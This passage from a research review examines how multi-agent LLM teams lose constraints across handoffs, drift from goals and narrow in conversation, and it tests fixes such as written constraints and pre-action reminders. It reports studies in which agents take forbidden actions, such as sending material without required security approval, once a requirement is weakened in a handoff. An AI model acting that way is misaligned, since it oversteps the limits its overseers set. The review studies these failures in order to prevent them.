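To keep it 95 percent of the time over ten handoffs, a team would need a rate of about 99.5 percent at each one.

This calculation assumes the handoffs are independent, so a constraint that has survived nine handoffs is no more likely than a new one to survive the next. It also assumes a lost constraint never returns. In practice, some constraints are easier to keep than others. If half of them always survive and the other half survive each handoff 90 percent of the time, the average for one handoff is still 95 percent, but about 67 percent survive all ten. The fragile constraints tend to be lost early, so most of those that remain are the ones that always survive.

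In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) measured how many facts survive a chain of handoffs between agents. Each chain began with a brief of twelve invented facts, such as deadlines, quantities and prohibitions. Six agents in turn rewrote the whole brief, each seeing only the previous version. With a strong model, at least 97.3 percent of the facts survived all six handoffs in every format, and most of the loss occurred in the first rewrite. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 61 to 82 percent survived.

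Whether the losses followed a constant rate depended on the format of the message. The next table compares the small model's results with those expected from a constant rate of loss.

| Format | Facts left after one handoff | Predicted after six at the same rate | Measured after six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language, with an instruction to keep every fact | 96% | 79% | 82% |
| JSON, with a fixed set of labelled fields | 80% | 26% | 75% |
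| A list of labels and values, with no fixed set of labels | 77% | 20% | 62% |

The constant rate fits ordinary language fairly well but fits JSON badly. The small model lost a fifth of the facts when it first put them into JSON fields, but later agents copied the fields with little further loss. A test of a single handoff would therefore make ordinary language look much better than JSON, although JSON is only slightly worse after six handoffs.

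Later agents seldom repair a mistake. When Zeng changed a person's name in the message after the third handoff, the wrong name was still there after the remaining three handoffs in 83 to 100 percent of chains. This supports the assumption that lost information doesn't come back, though the agents couldn't have learned the right name from the rest of the message.

Zeng's agents only had to copy facts, while agents in a working team also turn findings into plans. In doing so, they can repeat a constraint but stop treating it as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline. A reviewer correctly notes that nobody has given the required security approval. The handoff lists the missing approval as a formality, and the next agent asks to send the summary.

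The researchers studied 1,296 cases in which the reviewer had correctly identified such a requirement. When they passed it on directly, it always survived and no agent chose a forbidden action. When they compressed the record over several simulated steps, the requirement weakened or disappeared in 97.2 percent of cases, and agents chose a forbidden action in 31.9 percent. When the handoff left someone downstream to deal with the missing approval, the requirement weakened or disappeared less often (76.7 percent), but forbidden actions were about twice as common (60.8 percent). Counting how many requirements survive therefore doesn't show how dangerous the losses are.

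These percentages don't estimate what happens in ordinary teams. Sun and colleagues designed the handoffs to test particular ways of weakening a requirement, and had one model simulate the whole series of compressions in a single response. They also told the final agent that a caveat alone was no reason to stop. The experiment is better evidence that a weakened requirement can change what an agent does than that agents weaken requirements nearly every time.

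### Which failures are most common?

Losing constraints is one of many ways a team of agents can fail. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 14 kinds of failure, in three categories, based on runs of seven systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. An early version, from April 2025, used more than 200 runs, and the final version, from October, used 1,642.

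| Category | Examples | Share in April 2025 | Share in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Ignoring the task's requirements; repeating steps; not knowing when to stop | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Coordination between agents | Not asking for clarification; wandering off the task; acting against one's own reasoning | 36.9% | 32.3% |
| Verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or incorrectly | 21.3% | 23.5% |

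These are shares of all the failures in the catalogue, not of runs, and one run can contain several failures. The categories kept the same order in the larger sample, which makes that order more believable. But the differences between versions suggest that the exact shares depend on which systems and tasks the researchers include.

Goal drift can fall under several categories of failure. The closest match is wandering off the task, which made up about 7 percent of failures in April. But the verifier that rejects a correct answer falls under verification failures, and a coder that ignores the safety target falls under failures to meet the specification. Repeating steps, the most common failure in April at about 17 percent, can be a symptom of drift or of a poor stopping rule. A steerer can use the catalogue to decide where to look, but not to measure how much of a team's failure comes from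 drift.

Three annotators applying the definitions barely agreed at first (a kappa of 0.24), but reached 0.88 after several rounds of revising the definitions together. Someone who applied the catalogue without that practice might get different shares.

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't be enough, because many failures come from how the team is organised. They changed the roles and structure of some teams, which improved ChatDev's results by 15.6 percent but didn't make it reliable. The underlying models were mostly from the GPT-4o and Claude 3 generation, so newer ones may well repeat fewer steps. Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments on safety leads are better evidence for the general argument, because they used newer models and changed only the organisation.

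The catalogue also describes teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some of the failures in the catalogue, including repeated steps and loss of the conversation history, depend on this shared setup. They don't arise in the same form when each agent keeps its own private context, as agents with different owners usually do. Such groups have other failures, such as one agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs.

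### Steering a trait without changing the outcome

Correcting a trait in every agent before a long run may not prevent drift. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* shows that such a correction can succeed in the model without changing the group's behaviour.

In the basic version of the experiment, three agents on the same model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or assigned jobs. The researchers ran this three times on each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They divided each conversation into blocks of ten rounds and turned the text of each block into a vector $e_t$ that represents its meaning. The distance from the start of the conversation is then

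$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_1),$$

which is 0 when two blocks have the same meaning by this measure.

Over the last 500 rounds, the average distance was only 0.192. The agents kept using new words but stayed close to their starting content. Separate conversations on the same model also resembled one another. The range of meanings in a fixed amount of text shrank slightly over time. Online discussions between people on matched topics moved about 0.14 further on the same scale.

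Sycophancy is one possible reason that conversations between agents narrow, since agents that agree with whatever they hear will probably have similar conversations. The researchers used activation steering to reduce sycophancy in Llama-3-8B, which cut its compliance score by 58 percent. They then let steered agents talk for 200 rounds. The content still narrowed, with no reliable difference from the unsteered group.

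The goal of this steering was a wider-ranging conversation, and lower sycophancy was only a means to it. The steering would have passed a test on one agent because it reduced sycophancy. To find out whether lower sycophancy widens the conversation, the steerer has to measure how wide-ranging the group's conversation is, preferably late in a long run.

This is weaker evidence that a group can undo the steering of its members. A single model that repeatedly read its own output also settled down after an early period of change, so the narrowing doesn't depend on agents influencing one another. Sycophancy may not have been its main cause. The experiment had only three conversations in each condition, so it could also have missed a moderate improvement.

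Other attempts show that the choice of measure matters too. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Raising it from 0 to 2 gave Phi-4 agents a vocabulary about 36 times as large, but their distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to produce more varied output made separate conversations less alike, but only because each broke down into different nonsense. A steerer who looked only at vocabulary size or at the similarity between conversations, without reading them, could have thought the problem was solved.

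Random disturbances every 30 rounds had no lasting effect on the group either. The fifty peers, by contrast, could stay on a new option because of hysteresis.

### Keeping a group on its goal

Written constraints have the strongest direct evidence, at least for preventing a known violation. Sun and colleagues restored the full requirement in 64 damaged handoffs, including the instruction to stop, what was missing, who could approve it and what to do in the meantime. The next agent then chose a forbidden action in none of the runs, down from 85.2 percent. In a related test, adding only the instruction to stop also reduced the rate to zero, but noting only that approval was missing left it at 73.4 percent. The record therefore has to state what an agent must not do, not only the reason.

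A team could keep such requirements in a shared file and have ordinary software copy them into every handoff, so that they reach the next agent even if a summary omits them. The agents still have to obey them. Sun and colleagues had told their agents to respect an explicit requirement, which made success more likely. Someone also needs the authority to update the file, because requirements can become outdated.

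The evidence for restating the goal is more mixed. Arike and colleagues added a few sentences telling agents to pursue only their assigned goal and ignore the other one. This significantly reduced drift under pressure in every model but wasn't enough when agents had to switch goals. Menon and colleagues found that a more explicit prompt made GPT-5-mini recover consistently but did little for most other models. Both studies used the clearer wording from the start, so neither shows that repeating the goal halfway through would help.

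Better evidence supports reminding agents just before they act. When Sun and colleagues told agents to check for authorisation before acting on the same damaged handoffs, forbidden actions fell from 85.2 to 1.6 percent. The reminder did not repair the handoffs, so any other agent using them would have needed it too.

Shorter runs should reduce drift if they give agents fewer examples of bad behaviour to copy. Drift increased with the length of the temporary goal in both stock-trading studies. But a long stretch of repeated text caused little drift, so shortening runs alone may help less than removing the bad examples. Splitting a run into shorter ones also creates more handoffs, and information can be lost at each one.

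That loss can be large when agents are still working out how to do the task. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), agents explored 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. One agent played eight times and remembered everything. In a chain, eight fresh agents each played once and left the next one a note of at most 300 characters. After all eight attempts, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

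Most of the loss came from writing each summary from the previous summary. When each fresh agent received the full record of earlier attempts, the chain did as well as the single agent. When the writer of each note could read the full record instead of just the previous summary, the chain recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the worlds where the loss was largest, even though the notes were no longer than before. Asking agents to keep a structured list of what they had confirmed and ruled out changed little, because they couldn't record a rule they hadn't yet worked out. A shared file therefore preserves constraints that someone already knows better than it preserves half-finished discoveries.

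Liu's results favour giving a fresh agent the full record, while Menon and colleagues' results suggest that a full record can pass on drift. These results don't strictly conflict, because Liu's agents all pursued the same goal. Their record contained failed attempts but no drift to inherit, and it left out their reasoning. A sensible compromise is to give a fresh agent the original goal and constraints word for word, along with a summary of the full record. Researchers could test this in the stock-trading simulation by giving one new agent the drifted history and another the goal and a summary, then comparing how quickly each sells the wrong stocks.

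Using fresh agents is less likely to help in a population of peers. The fifty peers had no memory, so each was effectively a fresh agent at each choice, yet on the gender question the majority still kept them choosing B. To move such a group back, a steerer has to change what its members see around them.
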